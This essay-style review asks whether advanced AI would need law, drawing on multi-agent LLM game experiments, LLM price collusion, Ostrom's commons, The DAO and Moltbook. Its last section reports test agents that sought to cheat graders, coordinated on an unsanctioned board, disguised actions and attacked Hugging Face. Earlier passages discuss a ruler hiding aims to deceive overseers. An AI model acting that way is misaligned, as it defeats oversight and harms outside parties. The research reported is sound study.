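Most of Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law*, due to appear in the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology, concerns a world with many AI agents instead of a single machine ruler. In one example, an entrepreneur sets up a company staffed by AI agents. One agent collects data from websites, another designs a product using patent databases, and a third prepares forecasts for investors. They might breach a website's terms, infringe a patent or mislead the investors, so in practice they will either obey or break the law, whether or not courts recognise them as persons.

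Kolt expects such agents to use the law as well. An agent that buys market data needs a contract, and it may want to sue if the seller doesn't deliver. It might have to hire a human to do so, because AI agents don't have the legal standing to bring a case. Dai predicts that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves. But Kolt's agents also deal with people and ordinary companies, whose minds nobody can inspect, and contracts remain useful for that.

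It may be hard to make these agents obey. A court could order someone to confiscate an agent's assets or delete it, but people may be unable to switch off a superintelligence, and threats might not deter it. Kolt sees more promise in agents that treat the law as a standard for their own conduct, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought people do in a healthy legal system. It is still unclear whether anyone can build such an agent, or how to tell it from one that behaves well only when observed.

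AI agents may also write the laws that apply to them. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a water-meter law drafted by ChatGPT. An agent that traded cryptocurrency and also drafted the rules for it could make them lenient. If most agents run on a few models, an AI judge might approve an AI legislator's mistake because it would have made the same one. Dividing power among rival branches of government, as Madison proposed, would then offer little protection.

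Kolt's forecasts rest partly on an analogy with corporations, which have also shaped the laws that bind them. The analogy may fail for machines much more capable than any company. As far as it holds, it suggests that advanced AI would bring more laws and more parties trying to influence them.

### One ruler for the whole world

A superintelligent singleton would be the most extreme version of a wise decision-maker. Bostrom, who coined the word "singleton", says the decision-maker at the top of one could be a world democracy, a dictator or an AI.

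Torres argues for an AI singleton because of the dangers of not having one. New technologies with both peaceful and military uses are giving small groups, and even individuals, the power to do damage that once took an army. If one person in ten million wanted to kill as many others as possible, a world of eight billion would have 800 such people. Some scholars therefore want states to watch their citizens much more closely. Torres objects that the spread of these technologies also weakens states, which may lose the ability to enforce the law. Torres thinks the only plausible way to avoid this is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence and founded on a "post-singularity social contract".

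The danger is worth taking seriously, but this argument is better support for the claim that ordinary states are inadequate than for the claim that a superintelligence must rule. Faster vaccines or strict control of a few key materials might also give enough protection, and a friendly superintelligence could help states with both while leaving them in charge. Torres also presents the argument as a reason to work on the control problem, which is how to ensure that a superintelligence benefits humanity. Until someone solves it, the supersingleton might be more dangerous than the 800 people.

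Wolf Tivy doubts that any singleton, or sole world ruler, could last. In Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, he argues that a ruler who changes the world undermines the assumptions behind its own values. Liberty was a clearer idea in eighteenth-century America than it is now, partly because of what Americans did with it. A machine with orders to protect "persons" might have similar trouble once minds could be copied or merged. Tivy also expects a singleton to split into factions. It would have to divide its work among data centres or departments, which would compete for resources even if they shared ultimate aims. It would also lack the foreign rivals that give a state's factions a reason to stick together.

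Human history gives this argument some support, but there is little evidence about machines. Tivy cites several theorems about the limits of self-reference, including Löb's theorem, as a sign that perfect unity may be impossible. But Löb's theorem also allows the programs that Barasz and colleagues studied to cooperate. A singleton could also do enormous good or harm without being perfectly stable, for example if it ruled for 500 years before falling apart.

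If Tivy is right, the claim that advanced AI would remove the need for rules is no stronger. He expects the factions to compete and sometimes go to war, and any that preferred peace would need terms for living together.

### What the founders would have to settle

Even if a singleton could last forever, the people who set it up would have to decide what it was for, what it must not do and how it could change. They would answer the usual questions of government all at once, and later generations might have no chance to answer them differently.

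The machine could not look for the best decision without a measure of better and worse. The speed formula needed a price for an hour of travel and for the harm from a crash, and a machine that ruled the world would need to compare almost everything people care about. The founders could tell the machine to work out what humanity would want on reflection, as Yudkowsky once proposed, but they would still have to decide whose wishes counted.

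People would also have to decide what limits to place on the ruler, even if they chose none. A ban on altering people's minds without consent, for example, would have to be built in before the ruler took power, because afterwards it could refuse. Torres's social contract would presumably contain such terms, but people would still need rules for agreeing on them, including who may sign and what happens to those who won't.

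An AI ruler would not have to die, but succession would still be a problem. Engineers or the AI itself would replace parts of it, and after enough changes it could effectively be a different ruler. The founders would have to specify which changes needed approval and who would give it. Writing about kings, Locke repeats a saying that good princes have been the most dangerous to their people's liberties, because people let a good prince go beyond the law, and a worse successor then claims the same power as his right.

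Founders also make mistakes. The United States Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and allowed no amendment to that clause before then. The clause expired after about twenty years, but a singleton's founders could write one that never expired, and their ruler could enforce it.

### Whether a good enough ruler needs limits

A defender of the wise ruler can answer that these worries assume a flawed ruler. Limits block good decisions as well as bad ones, so they could only reduce the good done by a ruler that never made a bad decision.

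Simple arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose a panel of human reviewers catches every bad decision but also blocks 1% of the good ones by mistake. If the ruler gets one decision in a thousand wrong, the panel blocks about ten good decisions for each bad one it stops. If the ruler gets only one in a million wrong, that number rises to about 10,000, so the panel is worth having only if a typical bad decision does more than 10,000 times as much damage as blocking a good one.

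But the founders would not know the machine ruler's error rate. Suppose they are 99% sure that the rate is one in a million, but think there is a 1% chance that the machine has hidden aims and will decide one case in ten wrongly. They should then expect an average error rate of about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the chance of hidden aims. On that estimate, the panel again blocks only about ten good decisions for each bad one it stops. This assumes that the machine could not deceive the panel, which is doubtful if the machine is much cleverer than the panel's members.

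The founders could reduce the panel's drawbacks by having it review only irreversible decisions, such as changing the ruler's aims or abolishing the panel. A good ruler would understand why they wanted this, because it would know that they could judge its character only by its conduct and whatever they could understand of its inner workings. A ruler with bad aims would have good reason to behave well until nobody could stop it.

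## Experiments: how groups of AI agents behave with and without rules

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems treat one another by putting groups of them into simple games and changing the rules. The players are usually large language models, like those behind ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text. A program describes the situation to each model, which replies with a move, such as how many fish to catch.

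### A lake with enough fish

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, one of the best-known games. Five copies of the same model share a resource such as a lake. Suppose the lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, starts full, and the fish left after each catch double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and grow back to 100. If each takes 15, only 25 remain and grow to 50, and the next catch at that rate empties the lake.

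Only the most powerful models of the time kept the resource from running out, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents' ability to talk to one another was important to their success. The researchers also tried a prompt, quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), that warned agents what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents in a similar fishery make their own laws. In each round, they could propose laws, such as a cap on catches, written as short computer programs. Software checked each program, the agents voted, and any law that won a majority ran automatically. Eight models played each version of the game five times, for a total of 40 runs.

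In the easiest version, the lake could yield 50 units a round indefinitely, and the five agents needed only 35 between them. Of the groups without laws, 52.5% got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 75% of the groups with laws. This is only weak evidence that laws helped, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. Still, nearly half of the groups without laws failed even though there was enough for everyone. Someone who believes advanced AI would remove the need for rules could fairly blame these failures on bad planning, which a superintelligence would avoid.

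In the harshest version, the yield fell to 28 units, enough for four agents but not five. Only one in 40 groups with laws avoided starvation, and no group without laws did. The agents often proposed exiling members but almost always voted against it. Across all three versions of the game, only 1.6% of proposed exile laws passed when the preview named an agent who would be exiled.

Rehm then tried three changes to the harshest version. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised the success rate to 15%. Letting the models reason longer raised it to 27.5%, as did giving the group a treasury of 100 units. All eleven groups that succeeded through longer reasoning had exiled a member, but ten of the eleven that succeeded with a treasury kept all five members. The treasury result supports the argument from abundance, since a reserve nearly eliminated the need to exile anyone, although the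 agents still had to pass a law to share it out.

The single lawmakers were the same model as their subjects and enacted fewer laws than majorities did, so their results are not a fair test of a wise ruler.

### Whether more capable models cooperate more

The first GovSim results suggested that stronger models would cooperate better. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite in a public goods game. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens each and could choose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. Agents could put tokens into their group's common pot, which grew by 60% and was shared equally among the members. If all seven were in one group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it gave. Each agent therefore did best by giving nothing, although they all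 did better if everyone gave everything than if no one gave.

Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment with the same basic design. It almost always chose the group with sanctions. The model o1-mini, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, gave only 5.4 tokens and chose that group 28% of the time. Groups of models that cooperated well relied mostly on rewards, whereas people had relied more on punishment.

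The experiment does not show that reasoning makes models selfish, because all its reasoning models came from OpenAI and one of them, o3-mini, gave more when it reasoned more. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, though the last figure comes from a single run, while most of the other results are averages of five.

How a company trains its models may affect their willingness to cooperate more than their capability does. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that which company made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. Four Anthropic models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time, while two small, recent OpenAI models cooperated 1.5% to 6.3% of the time. Models from different companies played much more alike in competitive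 games. This fits Bostrom's view that an agent's skill at pursuing goals does not determine which goals it has.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the conflict of interest. Ten copies of a model spent 20 rounds on paid tasks, each of which required information that other agents held. Sending information cost nothing, and the sender kept a copy. The researchers told every agent to maximise the group's revenue.

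Even so, results varied widely among the eight models, each of which played five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as perfect players would have, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65%, and o3 only 17%. The less capable o3-mini completed 50%. The correlation between general ability and performance was 0.16, but with only eight models, the true correlation could be much stronger in either direction.

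To find out whether poor performers were unable or unwilling to help, the researchers automated half the exchange. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the ideal result, so it could do the rest of the job. When software made the requests and o3 answered them, o3 reached only 15%. In its written reasoning, o3 called one piece of information a "great bargaining chip", although it had nothing to gain by bargaining.

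The test is harder to interpret for o3-mini, which reached 50% when it made its own requests but only 17% when software made them. Simple unwillingness to share would not explain the drop.

### Models that cooperate unaided

Some models cooperate readily without any rule or incentive. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports tests of six models that played the prisoner's dilemma without reasoning before they answered. Five cooperated at least 93% of the time, and usually 100%, whether they could see no earlier rounds or as many as 80. The sixth, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one earlier round but only 25% when it could see 80.

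Older models also differed from one another. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more forgiving than people in repeated games, but GPT-4 refused to cooperate again after a single defection. Better reasoning about others did improve coordination. The survey describes a simple method in which a model predicts the other player's move before choosing its own.

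Willingness to cooperate may not last if people copy whatever succeeds. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each picked one of three models and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users whose agents did badly tended to copy those whose agents did well. On a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%), groups of four ended up at 57% to 91%, depending on the game. Groups of 64 ended up at 4% to 23%, and selfish instructions became dominant. Each figure is an average of 100 runs.

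The result for large groups resembles Kavka's prediction that uncompromisers would take over. But the agents could not talk or identify one another, so they had no way to agree on a rule or shun cheaters. Agents in larger groups also had more to gain by cheating. In the public goods game, an agent got back half of what it contributed in a group of four, but only a thirty-second in a group of 64.

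### What institutions add

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation. It used six model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and told every agent to maximise its own points. The models played four games in all possible match-ups, three times each. The table gives the results on a scale where 0 is what players get if all defect and 100 is what they get if all cooperate. The last column shows the results if the population gradually shifts towards the models that score best.

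| Arrangement | How it works | Average score | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | The same players keep meeting | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation | Partners change, but players can see one another's records | 23–32 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | Players may let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | Players may agree on payments that depend on their moves | 80 | 100 |

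The prisoner's dilemma shows how a contract can work. In the version used in the experiment, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose they agree that a lone defector must give the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 instead of 3, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, more than the 1 from defecting. Selfish players should therefore cooperate whatever they expect from the other. But the game itself made the transfers, so the experiment did not test whether agents could enforce contracts without outside help.

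The results from repeated play are the best evidence here for doing without enforced rules, because players respond only to how their partners have treated them, as Kavka's avengers do. Relying on reputation, as his guardians do, worked much less well. Giving models a fuller record, including how their partners' previous partners had behaved, made the result worse.

More capable models seemed better at using some of these institutions. With mediation, the reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 87, while the older GPT-4o scored 24. But without any institution, GPT-4o was the only model that cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and the other models exploited it.

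Rules can also help agents that already share a goal. Yadav and colleagues gave their agents a three-line protocol: ask for what you need, send what others ask for, and submit finished tasks at once. This doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83%. In a separate test, a bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth as much as a completed task, nearly tripled o3's output. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had cooperated well from the start, gained only about 2% from the protocol and 1% from the bonus.

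*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added leaders to a game based on GovSim. The leaders could recommend how much to catch, but each agent decided for itself. In 640 simulations with three models, groups that elected a leader every round harvested 55% more in total than leaderless groups and survived more than twice as long.

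The total harvest depended heavily on who led. Among groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful, those with a permanent leader told to care about the whole group harvested the most, at 221 units. Groups with elections harvested 179, leaderless groups 118, and groups with a permanent leader told to compete with the others 101. Elections therefore did worse than a reliably good leader but protected the group from a bad one.

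Some of the benefit of leadership may have come from the leaders' own restraint. They fished too, and some had instructions to be generous, while nobody in the leaderless groups had such instructions.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

Cooperation among AI agents can harm people outside the group. Suppose two petrol stations would each earn $1,000 a week at competitive prices, or $1,500 if both charged more. Either could attract customers by cutting its price, but the other would soon do the same. If both expect this, they may keep prices high without making an agreement. The stations can cooperate in this way because they compete repeatedly, and drivers pay more for petrol as a result.

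Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer investigated whether language models that set prices would collude without being told to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that older pricing programs could learn to keep prices high, but they often needed long training and competitors might be able to exploit them. Language models avoid those problems. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites Fish and her colleagues' work as part of the evidence that such models can settle on collusive prices or divide up a market without explicit instructions.

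*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes earlier work in which rewording the prompt does not seem to prevent this. But most experiments have used nearly identical agents in very simplified markets. Researchers also have little public data from real markets, because companies have only recently begun using language models to set prices.

Sellers may not need to be very intelligent to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026), which examines public rules as a remedy, mentions simulations from 2005 in which sellers following simple adaptive rules came close to producing as little as a monopoly would. It also describes research in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. A law against agreements between sellers would not cover this, because there is no agreement. Regulators might need a new rule for conduct that human sellers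 found hard to sustain.

### AI as a mediator between people

There is also evidence that AI can help people agree. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published experiments in *Science* with the "Habermas Machine", which uses language models as mediators. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a political question, and the system drafts a statement that they might all accept. They criticise the draft, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views tended to move closer together.

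This is encouraging, but agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on a decision. Members of a group divided over the voting age might all accept that young people deserve to be heard and still disagree about whether sixteen-year-olds should vote. The machine also needs a rule, because it predicts how each person would rank several drafts and then combines those rankings with a voting method. Arrow's theorem applies to that method as much as to any other.

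### What small games can show

These experiments show how current models act in small games, which is useful to anyone deploying them. They cannot settle how superintelligent agents would act, partly because current models' behaviour depends so much on their instructions. In Rehm's harshest conditions, agents voted for their own removal 91% of the time after reading a sentence about duty to the community, but only 2.5% of the time after reading one about self-interest. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would behave in either way.

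Familiarity may also affect the results. The models in *CoopEval* did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is partly because the game appears so often in the texts models learn from.

The experiments also leave out some of what defenders of the no-rules claim expect from superintelligence. The agents could not inspect one another's minds, merge, or redesign themselves to be trustworthy, and they usually had equal power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that earlier experiments with language models never gave one agent the right to take everything left in a shared pool. A superintelligence living among people might be much more like an agent with that right than like one of five equal fishers.

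Failures by current models are therefore weak evidence on their own, but researchers could still measure how much a rule improves results as models become more capable. If the no-rules claim is right, that improvement should shrink towards zero. The evidence is mixed. When agents shared a goal, the three-line protocol made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is what the claim would predict if future models resemble that one. But when each agent pursued its own points, mediation raised GPT-4o's score by about 38 points and that of the reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash by about 78, so the more capable model gained more from mediation.

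The strongest evidence against the claim would come from agents that shared a goal, had plenty of resources and did their individual tasks almost perfectly. If a rule still clearly improved their results, and the improvement did not shrink from one generation of models to the next, then selfishness, scarcity and incompetence could not explain why they needed it. A defender of the claim could still argue that superintelligence would break the trend, but would need a reason other than greater capability.

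## Observed cases: systems that tried to do without rules

Real attempts to manage without a government, in villages, among merchants and on computer networks, have run into problems that no experimenter chose in advance. Such a system can run smoothly for years while everyone agrees, so it helps to look at what people did when a dispute arose that nobody had planned for. Only a handful of cases have good records, and none involves a superintelligence.

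### Pastures, canals and fishing grounds

The best evidence for order without a state comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied communities that share a pasture, a fishery or a water supply. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin such a resource unless a government controlled it or divided it into private plots. *Beyond Markets and States*, the published version of her 2009 Nobel lecture, reports that large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world challenge the idea that governments always manage these resources better than users do. In laboratory games, people took less from a shared resource and earned more when they could talk, even though nothing enforced their agreements, and talking also helped the language models in GovSim.

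Elinor Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons* describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where families own their fields but share the high pasture. A 1517 regulation forbade anyone to send more cows up in summer than they could feed through the winter. A local official fines people who send too many and keeps half of each fine, so he has a reason to count carefully.

Farmers around Valencia in Spain have shared irrigation canals for centuries. They take water in a fixed order, and guards patrol the canals. In a severe drought, when that order would fail, a second rule gives water first to the crops that need it most. Disputes, including cases that neither rule covers, go to a court that meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The farmers elect its judges from among themselves.

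In the early 1970s, fishers in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, were fighting over the best fishing sites. After about ten years of trial and error, they settled on a system. Each September they list the usable sites and draw lots for starting positions. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, so everyone gets a turn at the good sites. A fisher who finds an intruder at a good site on his assigned day has every reason to complain, so the system needs no paid guards.

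Ostrom compared arrangements that lasted with others that collapsed. The lasting ones tended to share eight features, which she called design principles:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who get more out also put more in.
- Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
- The people who watch for violations are users themselves or answer to the users.
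- Penalties start small and grow if someone keeps offending.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Outside governments let the users make their own rules.
- Where the resource is part of a larger system, several levels of organisation share the work.

These communities are good evidence for part of what ideal anarchists believe, since their members governed themselves without a police force and were ordinary people rather than perfectly just ones. But they don't support the claim that people can do without rules, because Törbel regulates even cow grazing with a quota, an inspector and a fine.

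The state also played a role. The fishers of Alanya gave copies of their list to the mayor and the local police, and the seventh principle requires a government that chooses not to interfere. Ostrom also found failures, including other Turkish fisheries where too many newcomers with different interests arrived. Her successful groups consisted mostly of people who knew one another and expected their children to depend on the same water or grass. AI agents that start by the thousand and stop a few days later would not have these ties.

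### Merchants' private courts

Diamond dealers in New York settle most of their disputes without going to court, under a system the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described in 1992. When they join the Diamond Dealers Club, members agree to take disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators, who are also dealers. The club can fine a member who sues in an ordinary court instead. If the loser of a case doesn't pay, the club posts a notice in its trading hall and informs diamond exchanges in other countries. Dealers sell small, valuable stones on trust, so a member named in such a notice can hardly stay in business.

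Suppose one dealer lends another a stone, and it comes back with a chip that neither had noticed before. A contract probably wouldn't cover who pays. The club's arbitrators know how such chips happen and what dealers usually do about them, and they decide mainly on trade custom and common sense. The club copes well with unforeseen disputes because it has people with the authority to end them.

Most other commercial arbitration relies more on the state. The parties choose their judge and often their rules, but a government can enforce the decision if necessary. If a Greek shipping company loses a case against a Brazilian grain trader and refuses to pay, the trader can ask a court to seize the company's assets. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which their courts generally enforce such decisions.

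Arbitration supports Brennan and Freiman's reply to Kavka, but only for people who sign up beforehand. It doesn't cover a burglar who steals the stone or the villagers living next to the mine it came from, because they never joined the club.

### A declaration of independence for cyberspace

On 8 February 1996 President Bill Clinton signed a telecommunications law that made some indecent speech online a crime. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil-liberties group, replied the same day with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996). He told the governments of the industrial world, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." He wrote that the people of cyberspace had no elected government and were unlikely ever to have one. In the message he sent out with it, *A Cyberspace Independence Declaration*, he complained that swearing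 online could cost someone $250,000 under the new law.

Barlow expected the online world to have rules. He wrote that people there were forming their own social contract and would deal with real wrongs by their own means, and he thought all their cultures would accept the Golden Rule. But he believed governments could not enforce their laws there, because people online had no bodies to coerce.

*Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), by the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, documents how this worked out. In 2000, French anti-racism groups sued the American company Yahoo over Nazi memorabilia that people in France could see on its auction site. French law forbade displaying such items for sale, while American law protected it. Yahoo said it could not tell which visitors were French. Experts told the court that Yahoo could identify about 70% of them from their network addresses, and perhaps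 90% if it also asked people where they were. Yahoo had a French subsidiary that could be made to pay, and in January 2001 it announced a ban on such items throughout its auction sites. Barlow's argument about bodies was true of a visitor's pseudonym but not of companies, which have offices and bank accounts.

The auction site eBay is a harder case for believers in government because it began close to Barlow's ideal. Buyers and sellers rated one another, which kept most strangers honest when they traded old cameras and toys. But ratings did not stop professional swindlers, who could earn good ones on cheap items, cheat several buyers on expensive items and disappear. The company hired former prosecutors and came to rely on the police.

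Internet addresses raised a different problem, because a name such as "apple.com" can lead to only one place. For years an engineer, Jon Postel, managed the master list of names, and hardly anyone minded. By the late 1990s names had become very valuable. In January 1998 Postel asked eight of the twelve operators who relied on the official list to take it from his computer instead of one run by a US government contractor, and they did. An adviser to President Clinton told him to reverse the change, and he complied. Nobody had cheated, but two authorities had each thought the list was theirs to control. The government later handed day-to-day management to a nonprofit, which set up private arbitration for disputes over names.

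The usual verdict on the declaration is that it was both prescient and naive, as in the headline of Quartz's *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace*, published twenty years later. Barlow still stood by it in *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (Greenberg, 2016). He was right that people online would make many of their own rules, as Wikipedia's editors do. But in 1997 the US Supreme Court ruled that the speech restrictions he had protested were unconstitutional and struck them down, so one branch of government limited another, roughly as Madison intended.

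### The fund that ran on code

The creators of The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation") tried to replace managers and courts with a program. The program ran on Ethereum, a network of computers that all keep the same ledger of payments and programs. Ethereum has its own currency, ether, and no owner who can reverse a payment.

The DAO was an investment fund. From 30 April 2016, people could send it ether and receive tokens in return, and within a month it held ether worth about $150 million. Token holders were to vote on which projects to finance, and anyone who disliked a decision could take out their share. A few volunteers screened proposals, but no manager could spend the money. Under the published terms, the code overrode any English explanation that differed from it.

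On 17 June somebody found that the program paid departing investors before it recorded the payment, so an investor could withdraw the same money repeatedly before the balance changed. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund and worth more than $50 million, into a separate account. Luckily for the other investors, The DAO's code locked the money there for several weeks.

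Someone claiming to be the attacker soon published a letter. The writer said they had only used a feature of the code, which everyone had accepted as the terms, and threatened to sue anyone who took the ether away. This argument is stronger than it sounds, because if the code is the whole agreement, nobody can steal from the fund by doing something the code permits. The other investors thought they had joined an investment fund, and didn't think they had agreed to let the first person who found a mistake keep the money. Courts often hear contract disputes of this kind, but the code could not settle this one because the parties disagreed about what authority the code had.

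As Fortune (2016) explained, no authority could simply return the money. A group of volunteers calling themselves Robin Hood tried to take it back by hacking and partly succeeded. Programmers then planned to freeze the attacker's account, but dropped the idea at the end of June after finding that the freeze would expose the whole network to attack. The remaining option was a "hard fork", a new version of the ledger in which The DAO's ether went to an account that would pay the investors back.

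Ethereum had no procedure for deciding whether to fork. An improvised online poll weighted votes by the amount of ether each voter held. Voters with about 87% of the ether in the poll favoured the fork, but the poll covered only about 5.5% of all ether, so the owners of less than 5% had voted yes. In practice, the people who ran the network's computers decided, and most of them installed the new software. The fork took effect on 20 July. According to Fortune, critics pointed out that influential campaigners for the fork had invested their own money in The DAO. A judge with money in the fund would have had to step aside if a court had been deciding the matter.

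Some members refused to accept the change and kept the old ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic. By early September its currency had a market value of $119 million, and the attacker still held around $7 million of it.

The split was in some ways a very good outcome. Nobody fought, and each side got the ledger it thought was right. This was possible because a ledger is easy to copy. If the tokens had been deeds to houses, the two ledgers would soon have listed different owners for the same house, and someone would have had to decide which owner could live there.

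A defender of the no-rules claim can fairly say that a superintelligence would not have made such an elementary programming mistake. But even code that did exactly what its authors intended would not settle whose intentions to follow when investors disagreed. Because the founders had put their faith in the code, the investors had no one to ask.

A year later, in July 2017, the US securities regulator, the SEC (2017), announced that "virtual" organisations which sell digital assets are subject to federal securities law, whatever technology they use, though it brought no charges over The DAO. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* reports that the attack also changed how Ethereum governs itself, and describes it as one of the most consequential hacks in the industry.

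### A social network for AI agents

Moltbook, a website that opened in January 2026, lets AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. It became famous within days. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* quotes Elon Musk calling it "the very early stages of the singularity". Meta confirmed in March that it had bought the site.

Moltbook had rules and a moderator from the beginning. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, left much of the daily running to his own AI assistant. The assistant welcomed newcomers, deleted spam and banned users, according to Mediafax's *Moltbook*, a Romanian report based on NBC's. Each agent also worked from a checklist, fetching instructions from the website and carrying them out every few hours at first and later every 30 minutes.

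In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) used archived copies of these instructions to study what happened when the operator changed them. Their data covered 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. On 8 February the site limited new agents to three posts, 20 comments and one new community on their first day, and their average number of actions that day fell from about 33 to 4. General advice had much less effect. The instructions had long encouraged agents to vote for good posts, but few did. After the operator added voting to the checklist around 1 March, the share of comments with at least one favourable vote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, a small change measured over only four days.

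Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work on agents and soft guidance does not, which slightly oversimplifies the results. The number of posts fell by almost half after the same revision, which added an instruction not to post just because some time had passed. No software enforced that instruction. Its presence in the list agents carried out may have mattered more than whether anyone could enforce it.

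Spam was a problem the site had not foreseen, and the agents left it to the operator. Cryptocurrency promotions filled the main community. Agents could have voted them down, but only 1,084 of the site's 6.7 million comments ever received a downvote. In mid-February the operator banned such promotions from the main community, and by the last week of the month they made up about 15% of posts there. After further changes on 25 February, including looser rules on whom agents could follow, the share rose to 53%.

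Researchers disagree about whether the agents had norms of their own. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforced any. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents over the site's first month and reports that they converged on each community's norms and actively enforced them. Agents could have enforced norms by scolding one another in comments rather than by voting, but Zerhoudi and colleagues classed only about one in ten thousand relations between comments and the posts above them as a conflict, which suggests that scolding was rare. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds that activity on Moltbook follows many of the same statistical patterns as activity in human online communities. These patterns don't show whether agents enforced norms, because a few popular posts can attract most of the comments with or without enforcement.

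It is also unclear how many posts the agents made without human direction. TechRadar cites a CNBC report that people seemed to be directing individual posts, and a security lapse in the first week let anyone post under any agent's name. Moltbook is therefore decent evidence that an operator's rules change what agents do, but poor evidence of what they would do if left alone.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

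In July 2026 a much more capable group of agents actually ran unsupervised for several days. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each supposed to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and many of the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat.

On 8 July one of these agents worked out how to leave messages where others would find them. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Two of its authors work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them had also joined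 an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The agents were mostly trying to find out how the test would be marked. They had already worked out answers without doing the tasks properly, but believed that a grader would read the record of their actions and fail them for it. OpenAI had set up no such check, and the answers would have passed. The mistaken belief survived even though hundreds of agents had pooled their findings for days. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that METR examined also contained actions that agents had disguised, though all the cases METR found were small trials. The argument that machines could trust one another by inspection depends on such records being accurate.

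About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, so they may have understood and helped one another more readily than strangers would. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some situations. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for the test. METR's team had six days to study over a thousand very long records and had to leave most of the reading to AI systems that it describes as often unreliable. The agents were also not superintelligent. Some claimed to see patterns in computer failures after two or three events, and the next failure proved them wrong.

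With each other, though, the AI agents behaved rather like the good campers in Brennan and Freiman's story. They gave away useful discoveries, and METR noticed no free-riding. Some agreed to experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks. One agent promised to do this, then hesitated, and received a message that read "please honor commit".

The agents shared a goal, trusted one another and could write a message in seconds, but they still made rules. Within days they had set up a system on the board of owners for shared files, holds on things others were to leave alone, and vetoes. In one case the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file vanished. A teammate had a copy but was not allowed to replace the file. The rule didn't cover this situation, so the teammate relied on precedent. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced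 a countdown and went ahead when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked it.

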